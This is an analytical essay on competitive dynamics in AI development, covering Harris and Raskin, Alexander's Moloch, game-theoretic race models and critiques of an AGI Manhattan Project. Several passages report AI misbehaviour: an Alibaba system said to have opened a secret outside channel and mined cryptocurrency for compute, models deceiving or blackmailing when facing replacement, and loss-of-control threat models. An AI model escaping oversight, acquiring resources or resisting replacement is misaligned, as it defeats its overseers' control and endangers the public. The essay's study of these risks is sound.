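The 2023 talk deliberately set loss of control aside. Raskin called the "AGI apocalypse" a real concern but said that he and Harris had not come to talk about it, although they used the extinction survey at both the beginning and the end. Their main remedy was therefore to slow the public release of large language models while research continued, which safety researchers had told them would help most. Harris wanted the makers to prove that a system was safe, as drug companies must, instead of leaving the public to prove that it was dangerous.

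Harris also told people who worried about losing to China that careless deployment would make America lose, because it would leave society as incoherent as social media had. Raskin added that Chinese developers often followed American ones and learned from their open models. For example, Facebook had offered a new model to researchers, and someone leaked it online within days. Raskin's argument has become weaker since Chinese companies began releasing models that rival the best American ones.

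Slowing releases helps with harms that begin when the public gets the product, but it does much less about a system that escapes control inside the laboratory. Raskin himself described such a case in 2026, saying that a system at the Chinese company Alibaba had opened a secret channel to the outside world and begun mining cryptocurrency to buy itself more computing power. The company's security team at first thought it had found a hacker. If his account is right, a rule about public release would not have prevented this, because the system was still in training.

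By then both men were talking much more about control. In his April TED talk, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, Harris (2025) said he used to be very sceptical when friends in the field warned about AI that schemes and lies. Recent evidence had changed his mind, including models that deceived people when told developers were about to replace them. A year later, on The Great Simplification, he acknowledged that models blackmail and deceive people when researchers "put them in certain situations". Behaviour in such tests is weaker evidence of how models ordinarily behave.

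His description of the race changed too. In 2023 he said companies were competing to put a chatbot in everyone's life. By November 2025 he was saying that their real goal was to automate AI research, so that a hundred million copies of an AI researcher could work on the next system. In the earlier version, winning meant having the most users, who were also the main victims, whereas in the later version a company could win, or lose control, before the public had seen the product.

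Harris also continued to use the older argument, often when speaking to officials and executives. Omoro's *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit* reports that Harris told the summit, run by the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, that competition was pushing safety aside much as it had in the early days of social media. He called for a new agency to audit AI systems and suggested using AI to help governments keep up. DLD's *Why Tristan Harris Fears a "Race to Recklessness" in AI* records that he again spoke of a race to recklessness at a Munich conference in 2025, and said that a thousand times as much money went into making AI more powerful as into making it safe.

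Harris and Raskin use the social media analogy partly to claim foresight. Raskin said in 2026 that nearly everything the two had predicted about social media since 2013 had come true. Their record on AI is mixed so far. The "race to intimacy" was a good forecast, made before companion chatbots became a subject of lawsuits and legislation. They also said that every check that relies on recognising a face, voice or document would break in 2023. Forgers did get much better tools, but banks still use such checks.

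### The narrow path

In the TED talk, Harris described two ways AI could go wrong even if people can control it. If everyone gets powerful AI, he expects chaos, with floods of fake media, far more hacking, and amateurs doing dangerous things with biology. If governments and a few companies lock it down, he expects a dystopia in which they hold unprecedented wealth and power. His "narrow path" between these outcomes is to match power with responsibility at every level.

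That is a description of the goal more than a route to it, but Harris also named some first steps:

- restrict AI companions for children
- make developers liable for certain harms
- prevent mass surveillance
- protect whistleblowers, so that employees do not have to give up millions of dollars to warn the public

These proposals were already more definite than those in 2023, when Harris ended by saying "We don't know what the answers are". He and Raskin had suggested that companies release models more slowly, check who was getting access to them, and pay for the damage the models did, as parents pay when their child breaks something in a supermarket.

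In 2026 the organisation published *The AI Roadmap*, a report that sets out seven principles and proposes changes to law, product design and social norms for each. Its policy staff want the law to treat AI as a product, so that makers owe users the same care as car manufacturers do. They point to the AI LEAD Act, a bill from the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley that would make this federal law. Companies resist the idea. Character.AI, for example, argued in court that the constitution protects its chatbot's output as speech. The staff also want safety tests before release, independent audits and a national law to protect whistleblowers. Raskin suggests taxing computing chips and giving every citizen a share in the AI companies.

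Some of the advice is no sharper than before. In the same podcast episode, Harris and Raskin invited listeners to join a "human movement" that includes lobbying for laws and diplomacy between countries, but also turning off phone notifications and smiling at a baby on a plane.

Most of the new detail concerns harms like those of social media. Liability suits these harms because it makes companies pay for the damage they do to others, so that safety becomes cheaper than carelessness. It would do little to deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Independent testing and whistleblower protection could help with both kinds of harm if outsiders can examine systems while companies are still building them. For the race between the leading companies and countries, Harris proposes "red lines" that would keep humanity in control, and cites the treaty that restricted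 nuclear testing as a precedent. He has said much less about how such an agreement would work, and Raskin admitted in 2026 that "there is no clear path here".

Harris and Raskin's answer to this part of the problem is to make everybody aware of it. *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which both men appear, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Raskin says it presents the hopes for AI as strongly as the fears and shows how the race to deploy creates the risks. Harris says it leaves open how to steer towards a better future. Their model is *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that reached about 100 million Americans in the 1980s. Raskin says it depressed President Ronald Reagan and made room for what Raskin calls the Reykjavik accords. But the 1986 Reykjavik summit ended without an agreement, though it prepared the way for a treaty the next year, and the film was at most one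 influence among many.

Raskin thinks the race will end when "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs "the fear of me losing to you". He once described some recent cases of AI misbehaviour to an audience of one or two hundred people at the United Nations and asked who had heard of them. Two or three raised their hands. He found this terrifying but also hopeful, because people may act once they learn of a danger. That may be true of diplomats, but by his and Harris's own account, the executives running the race have known about the danger for years. A film cannot give those executives the reason they need to believe that their rivals will stop when they do.

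## Moloch and the prisoner's dilemma

The executives Harris and Raskin describe in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2023) keep going because none of them can rely on the others to stop. Scott Alexander described the general form of this problem in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), where he asked why people keep up arrangements that all of them hate.

In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrificed their children. The poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for whatever fills the world with prisons, smokestacks and asylums. Scott Alexander used it for competition that leaves everyone worse off even though nobody wants that result. He did not believe in a literal demon, but thought that picturing the system as a person makes it easier to see that nobody is in control of it.

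### Alexander's traps

Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks out against it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody dares to stop, because the others, afraid of being killed themselves, would kill anyone who did.

He admits that this is contrived and goes on to fourteen more familiar cases. A garment manufacturer might like to pay his workers more, but he would have to raise his prices and lose customers to cheaper rivals, some of whom would also like to pay more. Countries spend large parts of their budgets on missiles that sit unused, because a country that didn't might be invaded by one that did. Rats on an island with plenty of food have time to make art until they multiply and food runs short. Then the rats who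 give up art to look for food leave more descendants, and after some generations no rat makes art.

Alexander calls these situations multipolar traps. Several parties compete for one thing, such as profit, territory or offspring, and none controls the rest. A chance comes up to get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance do better, and the others copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race to the bottom in which AI companies all end up investing less in safety than they would like, without changing their relative positions.

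If competition always worked like this, the world would be much worse than it is, so Alexander lists four things that hold it back:

- Spare resources let people do things that do not help them compete, as the rats did before food ran short.
- Physical limits make some cruelty unprofitable. A slave owner who does not feed his slaves gets less work out of them.
- Companies and politicians often have to please people to win. A coffee plantation cannot sell terrible coffee, though it might use a pesticide that makes its customers ill if they don't know about it.
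- People can coordinate, by making rules and punishing those who break them. Governments do this.

He expects technology to wear away the first three, leaving only coordination. Robots, for example, do not need food or sleep, and an employer who has them no longer needs to please workers. A government can coordinate its own companies, but it competes with other governments, and a country that stays out of a dangerous race still has to face foreign armies and companies. Alexander therefore wants a "Gardener" over the whole universe. The only candidate he can find is a superintelligence that shares human values and is so far ahead that it can suppress every competitor.

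Alexander's answer is awkward for anyone who thinks the AI race is itself the catastrophe. He regards a superintelligence with the wrong goals as the worst trap of all, but his way out also involves one entity getting far ahead of everyone else. This is the same decisive advantage as in the usual story, except that a machine holds it. People who accept his answer and trust their own side to build the right superintelligence have a strong reason to race.

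*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, argues that Scott Alexander is too pessimistic because he assumes people are completely selfish, and that cooperation can win if they are only 95% selfish. The figure is rhetorical, but small amounts of decency do change the outcome in some of his cases.

The essay also uses one name for different kinds of trap. If everyone in the country of electric shocks stopped on the same morning, nobody would have a reason to start again, so the citizens only need to learn that the others are ready to stop. Garment manufacturers who all raised wages together would each still gain by quietly lowering them, so they need somebody to enforce the agreement. Nobody can say whether the AI race has a way out without first knowing which kind of trap it is.

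### Moloch and AI

Liv Boeree, a British poker champion who trained in astrophysics, brought the idea to a much wider audience. In 2023 she discussed it with Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on public understanding of catastrophic risks. Their *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* examined how AI would increase the pressure in an economic system that already rewards harmful competition. According to an unsigned summary, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, they described capitalism as a kind of misaligned superintelligence. The comparison is a stretch, because governments can tax companies, regulate them and break them up, while the worry about a misaligned superintelligence is that nobody could control it in such ways.

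Boeree gave a talk, *The dark side of competition in AI*, at a TED conference on AI that October, and explained her view at more length to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (Greenberg, 2023). She says competition is healthy when what rewards each player is also good for the whole, as it mostly is in the Olympics. She thinks the race to AGI has become less healthy as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have joined Google DeepMind, which was once alone in it, because each company has more reason to put its resources into progress rather than safety.

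Boeree is less gloomy than Alexander because, she says, people have escaped such traps before. The Montreal Protocol banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. By her count, treaties helped cut the number of nuclear weapons from about 60,000 to about 13,000 in thirty years. The Antarctic Treaty has reserved the continent for peaceful science since 1959.

These cases show that people can sometimes escape a multipolar trap, but they are weaker evidence that this could happen with AI. Manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals with others, the nuclear powers kept enough weapons to deter each other, and no government expected Antarctica to give it the decisive advantage that some expect from AGI.

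Boeree also wants company leaders to refuse to race and to compete on safety instead. She praised Anthropic's scaling policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, though Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had eased it. When she posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum as *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, a researcher who works on game theory and AI approved of almost all of it but doubted her appeal to leaders, because those who refused to race might lose their jobs. The researcher thought it more important to reduce the penalties for refusing. That seems right, since by Boeree's account the trap does not depend on bad people.

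### Three games

Game theorists usually introduce this kind of trap with the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two prisoners separately and invite each to inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

A worked example shows when an AI race has this structure. Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 70 points. If one wins, it gets 100 and the loser gets 20. A catastrophe gives both 0. A developer that races alone always wins. If both race, they have equal chances of winning, so without a catastrophe each can expect 60, the average of 100 and 20.

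Now let *p* be the chance that racing by anyone causes a catastrophe. Racing alone is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), and racing against another racer is worth 60 × (1 − *p*). Holding back while the other races is worth 20 × (1 − *p*), since the catastrophe would hit the careful developer too. The table gives the results for two values of *p*, and for a case where two racers are much more dangerous than one.

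| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back against a racer | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 70 | 54 | 18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 60 | 70 | 36 | 12 | Trust dilemma |
| 0.1 with one racer, 0.8 with two | 90 | 70 | 12 | 18 | Chicken |

At 0.1, a developer does better by racing whether the other holds back (90 against 70) or races (54 against 18). So both race and get 54 each, though each would have got 70 if both had held back.

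At 0.4, a developer that expects the other to race still does better by racing, because 36 is more than 12. But a developer that expects the other to hold back now does better by holding back too, because 70 is more than 60. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes. Which one they reach depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

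The dividing line between these two games is *p* = 0.3, because racing alone beats joint restraint only below that risk, when 100 × (1 − *p*) is more than 70. A developer who faces a racer does better by racing at any risk short of certainty, since 60 × (1 − *p*) is more than 20 × (1 − *p*).

Past the threshold, a developer should still hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will. The confidence it needs falls from about 97% at 0.31, just past the threshold, to 71% at 0.4 and 14% at 0.8.

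In the third case, a lone racer can take some care, but two racers push each other into recklessness. Each wants to race only if the other does not. This is the game of chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves. Each side gains by convincing the other that it will never give way, but if neither gives way, they crash. With these payoffs, the game becomes chicken once the chance of catastrophe when both race exceeds 0.7. In one equilibrium, each side chooses at random, racing about 77% of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about one half.

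These numbers are all invented, and changing them changes the threshold. If a government valued joint restraint at only 40, because it thought a shared or delayed AGI much less valuable than its own, it would do better by racing alone at any risk below 0.6. Rendall and colleagues similarly think that in practice officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

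The players also act on the risk they believe in, which may differ from the true risk. Hinton's lower figure for the danger from AI, 10%, would put the developers in a prisoner's dilemma, and his higher one, more than 50%, would put them in a trust dilemma. He was not estimating the risk of racing in particular, but the comparison shows that the disagreement about control could change which dilemma the developers face.

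People may also take risks when the expected payoff favours caution. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when the maximum risk to themselves was 0.9. This is only weak evidence about governments, because the participants faced no real catastrophe. The risk also fell only on the participant who took it. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of a race over many rounds, likewise puts the danger on the developers who cut corners. Loss of control would also harm careful developers, which makes care less rewarding.

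### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Unlike the two-player games, it can show what happens when more competitors join. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

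A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing by *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so cutting safety adds less to the danger it faces.

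The formulas for the other cases are longer. With enmity at its maximum and μ = 2, they give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely in this model, as Boeree would expect. More surprisingly, so does every team knowing everyone's capability, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is have no reason to react to a rival just behind them.

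Neither result always holds. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with many teams the winner is rarely weak. When capability varies widely (μ = 10), two teams have a 1.3% chance of disaster and five have a 0.5% chance. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. For five teams that know nothing about capability, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses their model to study another remedy, in which companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits they make, so that those that lose the race are less badly off.

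The advantage of ignorance seems to contradict Boeree, who told Greenberg that Moloch thrives on poor information. In her example, a runner thinks each of thirty opponents has a 5% chance of doping. At least one of them is then very likely to be doping, and the runner can easily talk himself into it too. But the runners have agreed not to dope and want to know whether the others are keeping the agreement, whereas the teams in the model have no agreement and make only one choice.

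A later model suggests that secrecy does harm once rivals are trying to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Low risk sustains endless racing and high risk rules it out, much as in the worked example. Hiding capabilities makes it harder for the firms to keep to a safe pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other has sped up. So governments should probably not take the 2013 result as a reason to keep capabilities secret.

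### Is it an arms race at all?

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, thinks people are too quick to assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, published in TIME in May 2023, she wrote, like Tegmark, that the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the wrong choice. Whether it is depends on factors that the phrase "arms race" leaves out, such as how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one side's precautions protect the other, and how bad it is to come second.

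She suggested imagining a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person thinks that although the ice may break if he sprints, Bob might sprint anyway, and he would at least sprint more carefully than Bob.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), written a few months earlier, Grace works out the payoffs for two sides that each have ten units of wealth and can build weapons for one unit. In an arms race, a side that builds alone takes the other's ten units, so both sides build. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so neither side has a reason to build. She also considers a game in which any building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. A side that builds alone then loses 1 unit on average, and if both build, each loses 6 on average. A side that refrains while the other builds loses 10. Each side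 therefore wants to do whatever the other does, as in the trust dilemma above. With these payoffs, a side does better by building whatever the other does if the risk is below 45%, and neither side should build if it is above 90%.

Grace also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability. In one example, AI is fairly safe, with a 7% chance of doom if it is unaligned, and the opponent is racing and somewhat more likely to use its victory badly. The best choice is still to put everything into safety and lose the race, because half of one side's safety work also protects the other side, so the careful side can make its rival's victory much safer. Without this spillover, giving up the race would not make the rival's victory any safer. Grace says these models are probably not very good, but they do show that a low risk of catastrophe and a reckless rival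 are not enough to prove that racing is wise.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace answers the objection that people are in fact racing by arguing that what people do does not show what is in their interests. A group of champions can play chess as hard as they like in a room where all the prizes are for checkers. She compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

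This is a good reply to people who say they have to race because everyone else is, but it is less good as a prediction. In the TIME essay she also pointed out that the payoffs for a player may differ from those for society. Most people don't much care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but an investor or a researcher who wants to be famous might care enough to run the risk. Some of the people racing may therefore understand their own interests well enough, while everyone else shares the danger.

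### Which traps have a way out

"Moloch" is the most fatalistic of these pictures, since nobody can negotiate with a system that has no one in charge. Boeree uses the name for the opposite purpose, because she thinks people can unite against an enemy with a face. Alexander's own list includes laws and enforcement, so he does not literally mean that only a god could stop the race. He despairs because there is no government over governments.

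In the suicide race and the Trojan horse, people are free to stop if they see the danger. Grace notes that people eat almost no sand, without any treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If building AGI were that plainly bad for the builder, good information would mostly be enough to prevent it.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who study AI governance, think the United States and China are in a trust dilemma over superintelligence. In such a dilemma, each side will hold back only if it believes in the danger and believes that the other side does too. A government that puts the risk at 0.4 but thinks its rival puts it at 0.1 will expect the rival to race, and will race too. Talks between scientists and shared evidence of danger can help here, though they could not in a prisoner's dilemma. Once both sides are holding back, neither gains by breaking away.

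Chicken also has outcomes in which one side stops, but that side gets 18 while the other gets 90. These payoffs reward whichever side seems more reckless, so publicly promising never to slow down may be a sensible tactic for each side, even if the result is disastrous for both.

Nobody stops in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face once and without an agreement. If they face it repeatedly, each can threaten to punish the other. Take the payoffs at a risk of 0.1, and suppose that each developer holds back until the other races and then races for ever. Cheating gains 20 points once, because 90 is 20 more than 70, and costs 16 in every later round, because 54 is 16 less than 70. Holding back pays if the chance of another round is at least 20/36, or about 56%. (This supposes that a catastrophe in one round would not end the game. If it would, cheating would pay even less.)

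That reasoning fits competition over ordinary releases, since a company that rushes out one model will face its rivals again over the next. It fits the last step to AGI badly, because a side that expects to win a decisive advantage also expects its rival to be unable to punish it in later rounds. With these numbers, restraint fails once the developers think the current round is more than 44% likely to be the last.

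The other reply is an agreement with penalties. With a penalty of more than 20 points for racing, each developer would do better to hold back if the other did, and the two would be in a trust dilemma. With a penalty of more than 36, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other did. Whoever imposes the penalty has to detect cheating and act before anyone has built something that cannot be undone. That is much harder between the United States and China than between a government and its own companies.

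## The case against a Manhattan Project for AGI

Agreements and penalties are ways to slow a race. In November 2024, a body that advises the United States Congress instead proposed a government programme to win the race to AGI.

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000. USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* describes the commission's mandate as reporting on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. The commission made 32 recommendations in 2024, by MeriTalk's count, and the top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. According to Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, the recommendation immediately drew the attention of AI policy researchers.

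### What the commission asked for

The original Manhattan Project was a secret army programme that built the first atomic bombs, whereas the commission wanted something closer to a very large procurement contract. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the USCC's report, recommends that Congress authorise and fund multiyear executive-branch contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders contractors fill first. The recommendation does not mention a sum, how anyone would control AGI, or what the government would do with it.

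They defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition goes beyond AGI to something close to superintelligence, which is the subject of most arguments about a decisive advantage.

Most of the chapter's evidence about AI shows an American lead. In 2024 Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, thought Chinese firms were at least two years behind in developing AI. Of the top 2% of AI researchers, 57% worked in the United States in 2022 and 12% in China, up from less than 3% in 2019. The chapter also documents Chinese subsidies, data policies and military contracts. But it does not show that China had a programme to build AGI, or explain why AGI in particular deserved a crash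 effort.

The gap between the two countries' models has narrowed since then, which makes the commission's worry about falling behind more reasonable. But that worry could equally justify export controls, chip factories or research grants. The case for a crash programme also depends on the premise that whoever gets AGI first gains an advantage that rivals cannot soon copy. The commission makes only the general claim that leaders in key technologies will tip the balance of power.

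### Tegmark's reply

The next day, Tegmark (2024) called the proposal a suicide race in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, a phrase he had used since 2023. The commission would find it hard to deny his usual premise that AGI could improve itself, because its own definition of AGI covers "every task", which includes designing AI.

Tegmark used the commission's own terms, calling AGI a threat to national security. He argued that a race gives people a strong incentive to hand decisions to the AI, so that an AI nobody controlled might already be running the financial and nuclear systems the programme was supposed to protect.

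He overstated two points. He wrote that the world's leading experts agree there is no way to predict or control such a system, but they disagree about how hard the problem is. He also accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. The recommendation does not discuss control at all, which is a serious omission in a proposal to build AGI and would have been a fairer criticism. His complaint about technical confusion is better founded. The chapter calls the company OpenAI "a closed model" and refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

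Officials who expect engineers to solve the control problem can dismiss most of Tegmark's reply. Later critics tried to find objections that those officials would have to accept.

### The trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs someone must hold to want a race also imply that racing would be a disaster. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence.

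Someone who supports a Manhattan Project for AGI in order to win a race must believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, since otherwise coming second would be tolerable. For that to happen, the superintelligence's capabilities would have to grow too fast for rivals to match, and it would have to be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The supporter must also believe that states understand this and act rationally to survive, because there is no race if other governments do not see what is at stake.

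Now consider the same situation from Beijing or Moscow. A nuclear power feels safe because it could retaliate after any attack. If it believes that an American project will take that ability away, it has as strong a reason to stop the project as Washington has to start it. It must also act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it will be helpless. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which Washington might avoid this, and reject all of them:

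- The rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then the United States would have no race to win.
- The project might stay secret. But its energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away.
- The rivals might hold back because they expect to win. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

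Spying makes the trap worse. If rivals can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the American project pays for their superintelligence as well as its own. The original Manhattan Project leaked important secrets to the Soviet Union. Security tight enough to prevent such theft would give rivals more reason to attack, and it would concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy.

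Even if the United States avoids both war and theft, loss of control is more dangerous if superintelligence confers a decisive military advantage. A system able to overwhelm the world's armies could also overwhelm its builder's. Loss of control is also more likely, because such an advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, which would leave engineers little time to replace control methods that had stopped working. This does not show that control would fail, but anyone who expects superintelligence to defeat every army on Earth cannot consistently treat an accident with it as a manageable technical problem.

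The last danger, concentrated power, remains even if the engineers keep control. Racing is meant to protect liberal democracy from Chinese authoritarianism, but a system that gave the United States power over every other country would also give its controllers power over the United States. Those controllers might be a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment. A coup today needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse illegal orders. A superintelligence would have to refuse them too, and there would have been little time or public debate to decide when it should. Katzke and Futerman think the best outcome might then be an "enlightened despotism".

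"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it could verify that the other was doing so.

The argument applies only to people who accept its premises. One of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might give a military advantage comparable only with nuclear weapons. The argument also applies to Amodei's 2024 plan for an entente of democracies. It applies less directly to the commission, which never said the advantage would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

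### A bid for monopoly invites sabotage

Some people who want the United States to compete hard also opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state tried to monopolise superintelligence, its rivals would want to stop it, because they would be in danger if that state lost control of its system and at its mercy if it kept control.

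Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would sabotage the rival's project, starting perhaps with espionage and covert interference in training, then moving to cyberattacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to make the project fail before it can succeed. They thought sabotage was easy enough that the leading AI powers were already in this standoff.

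*Superintelligence Strategy* objects to one kind of race, in which a state tries to get so far ahead that nobody can resist it. It does not ask the United States or China to stop competing. It recommends that the United States make more of its own advanced chips, adopt AI in its armed forces and economy, and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states. This position leaves room for considerable competition. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper, moved to Meta a few months later to lead its work on superintelligence.

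But nobody has drawn a clear line between competing and bidding for monopoly. A large data centre can serve customers one month and train a system for automating AI research the next. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in the way engineers use AI to write code. If a bid can grow out of ordinary business, a rival has no obvious moment to carry out its threat. A company may also cross the line without any government having decided to cross it.

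### What if winning is worth less?

Katzke and Futerman accept their opponents' premise that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who work on AI risk, question that premise in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing is not in the interest of even a selfish great power, because it would do more harm and bring fewer benefits than its supporters think. They say racing would make nuclear crises less stable and leave safety researchers less time, and the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

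The two papers object to racing under opposite assumptions. If the advantage is decisive, rivals will do almost anything to prevent it, and if it is not, it does not justify the danger. But a lead could be valuable for years without being decisive, as leads in aircraft and computers have been, and a government might reasonably pay a lot for it. Such a lead would justify investment, but hardly much risk of losing control.

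In a later paper with Matthew Rendall on the triple risk of an AI race (2026), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how fear alone could lead to war. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count planes and missiles, and tests of it are often wrong. Two governments might therefore both enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A weaker state that feared losing the ability to retaliate might copy the Soviet "dead hand", a partly automatic system for launching nuclear weapons. Governments could also be quicker to shoot in a crisis if they believed that a superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent, even if none could.

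Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an American monopoly would stay in safe hands or be used for safety. Aschenbrenner hoped that a large enough lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. This plan would require China to tolerate the lead and Washington to still care about the regime after winning. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

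Their alternative would cost much less than a Manhattan Project. A country can work on safety alone and give the results away, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. A better way of making AI follow instructions may also make it a better product, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

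### Which objections need loss of control

Someone who is confident that engineers will control superintelligence can still accept most of these objections, but fewer of them if they also doubt that superintelligence would be decisive.

| Objection to the project | Needs loss of control? | Needs a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| The winner loses control of its system | Yes | No |
| Racing takes time and money from safety research | Yes | No |
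| Rivals attack or sabotage the project | No | Rivals must expect one |
| The system's controllers escape democratic checks | No | Yes |
| Rivals steal the results | No | No |
| Misjudging the balance of power leads to war | No | No |

Theft alone would make the project a waste of money, far short of a catastrophe. War through misjudgement would be catastrophic, but arms races have long carried that risk, and governments have often accepted it. So a reader who expects AI to be controllable, and doesn't expect it to give any country a decisive advantage, has reasons to call a Manhattan Project foolish but much weaker reasons to call the race itself the catastrophe.

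### Do governments want what the argument assumes?

Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It counts domination by China as equal to extinction, because the American state would survive neither, so it decides to build. With these numbers, the United States would hold back only if verification lowered its estimate of the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%.

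Citizens may weigh the same risks differently from the state. Suppose a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. Then the 20% consists of a 2% chance of human extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. Let *w* be how bad domination is compared with extinction. Holding back is better when 0.02 + 0.18*w* is less than 0.10, or when *w* is below about 0.44. So a person who thinks domination is less than about 44% as bad as extinction should oppose a project that the state, on these assumptions, ought to build.

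People have disagreed before about whether to risk destruction to avoid subjugation. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the original Manhattan Project, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall, expressed the opposite preference. Katzke and Futerman think they can avoid the dispute, because war, loss of control and domestic upheaval would each hurt the state as well as its people.

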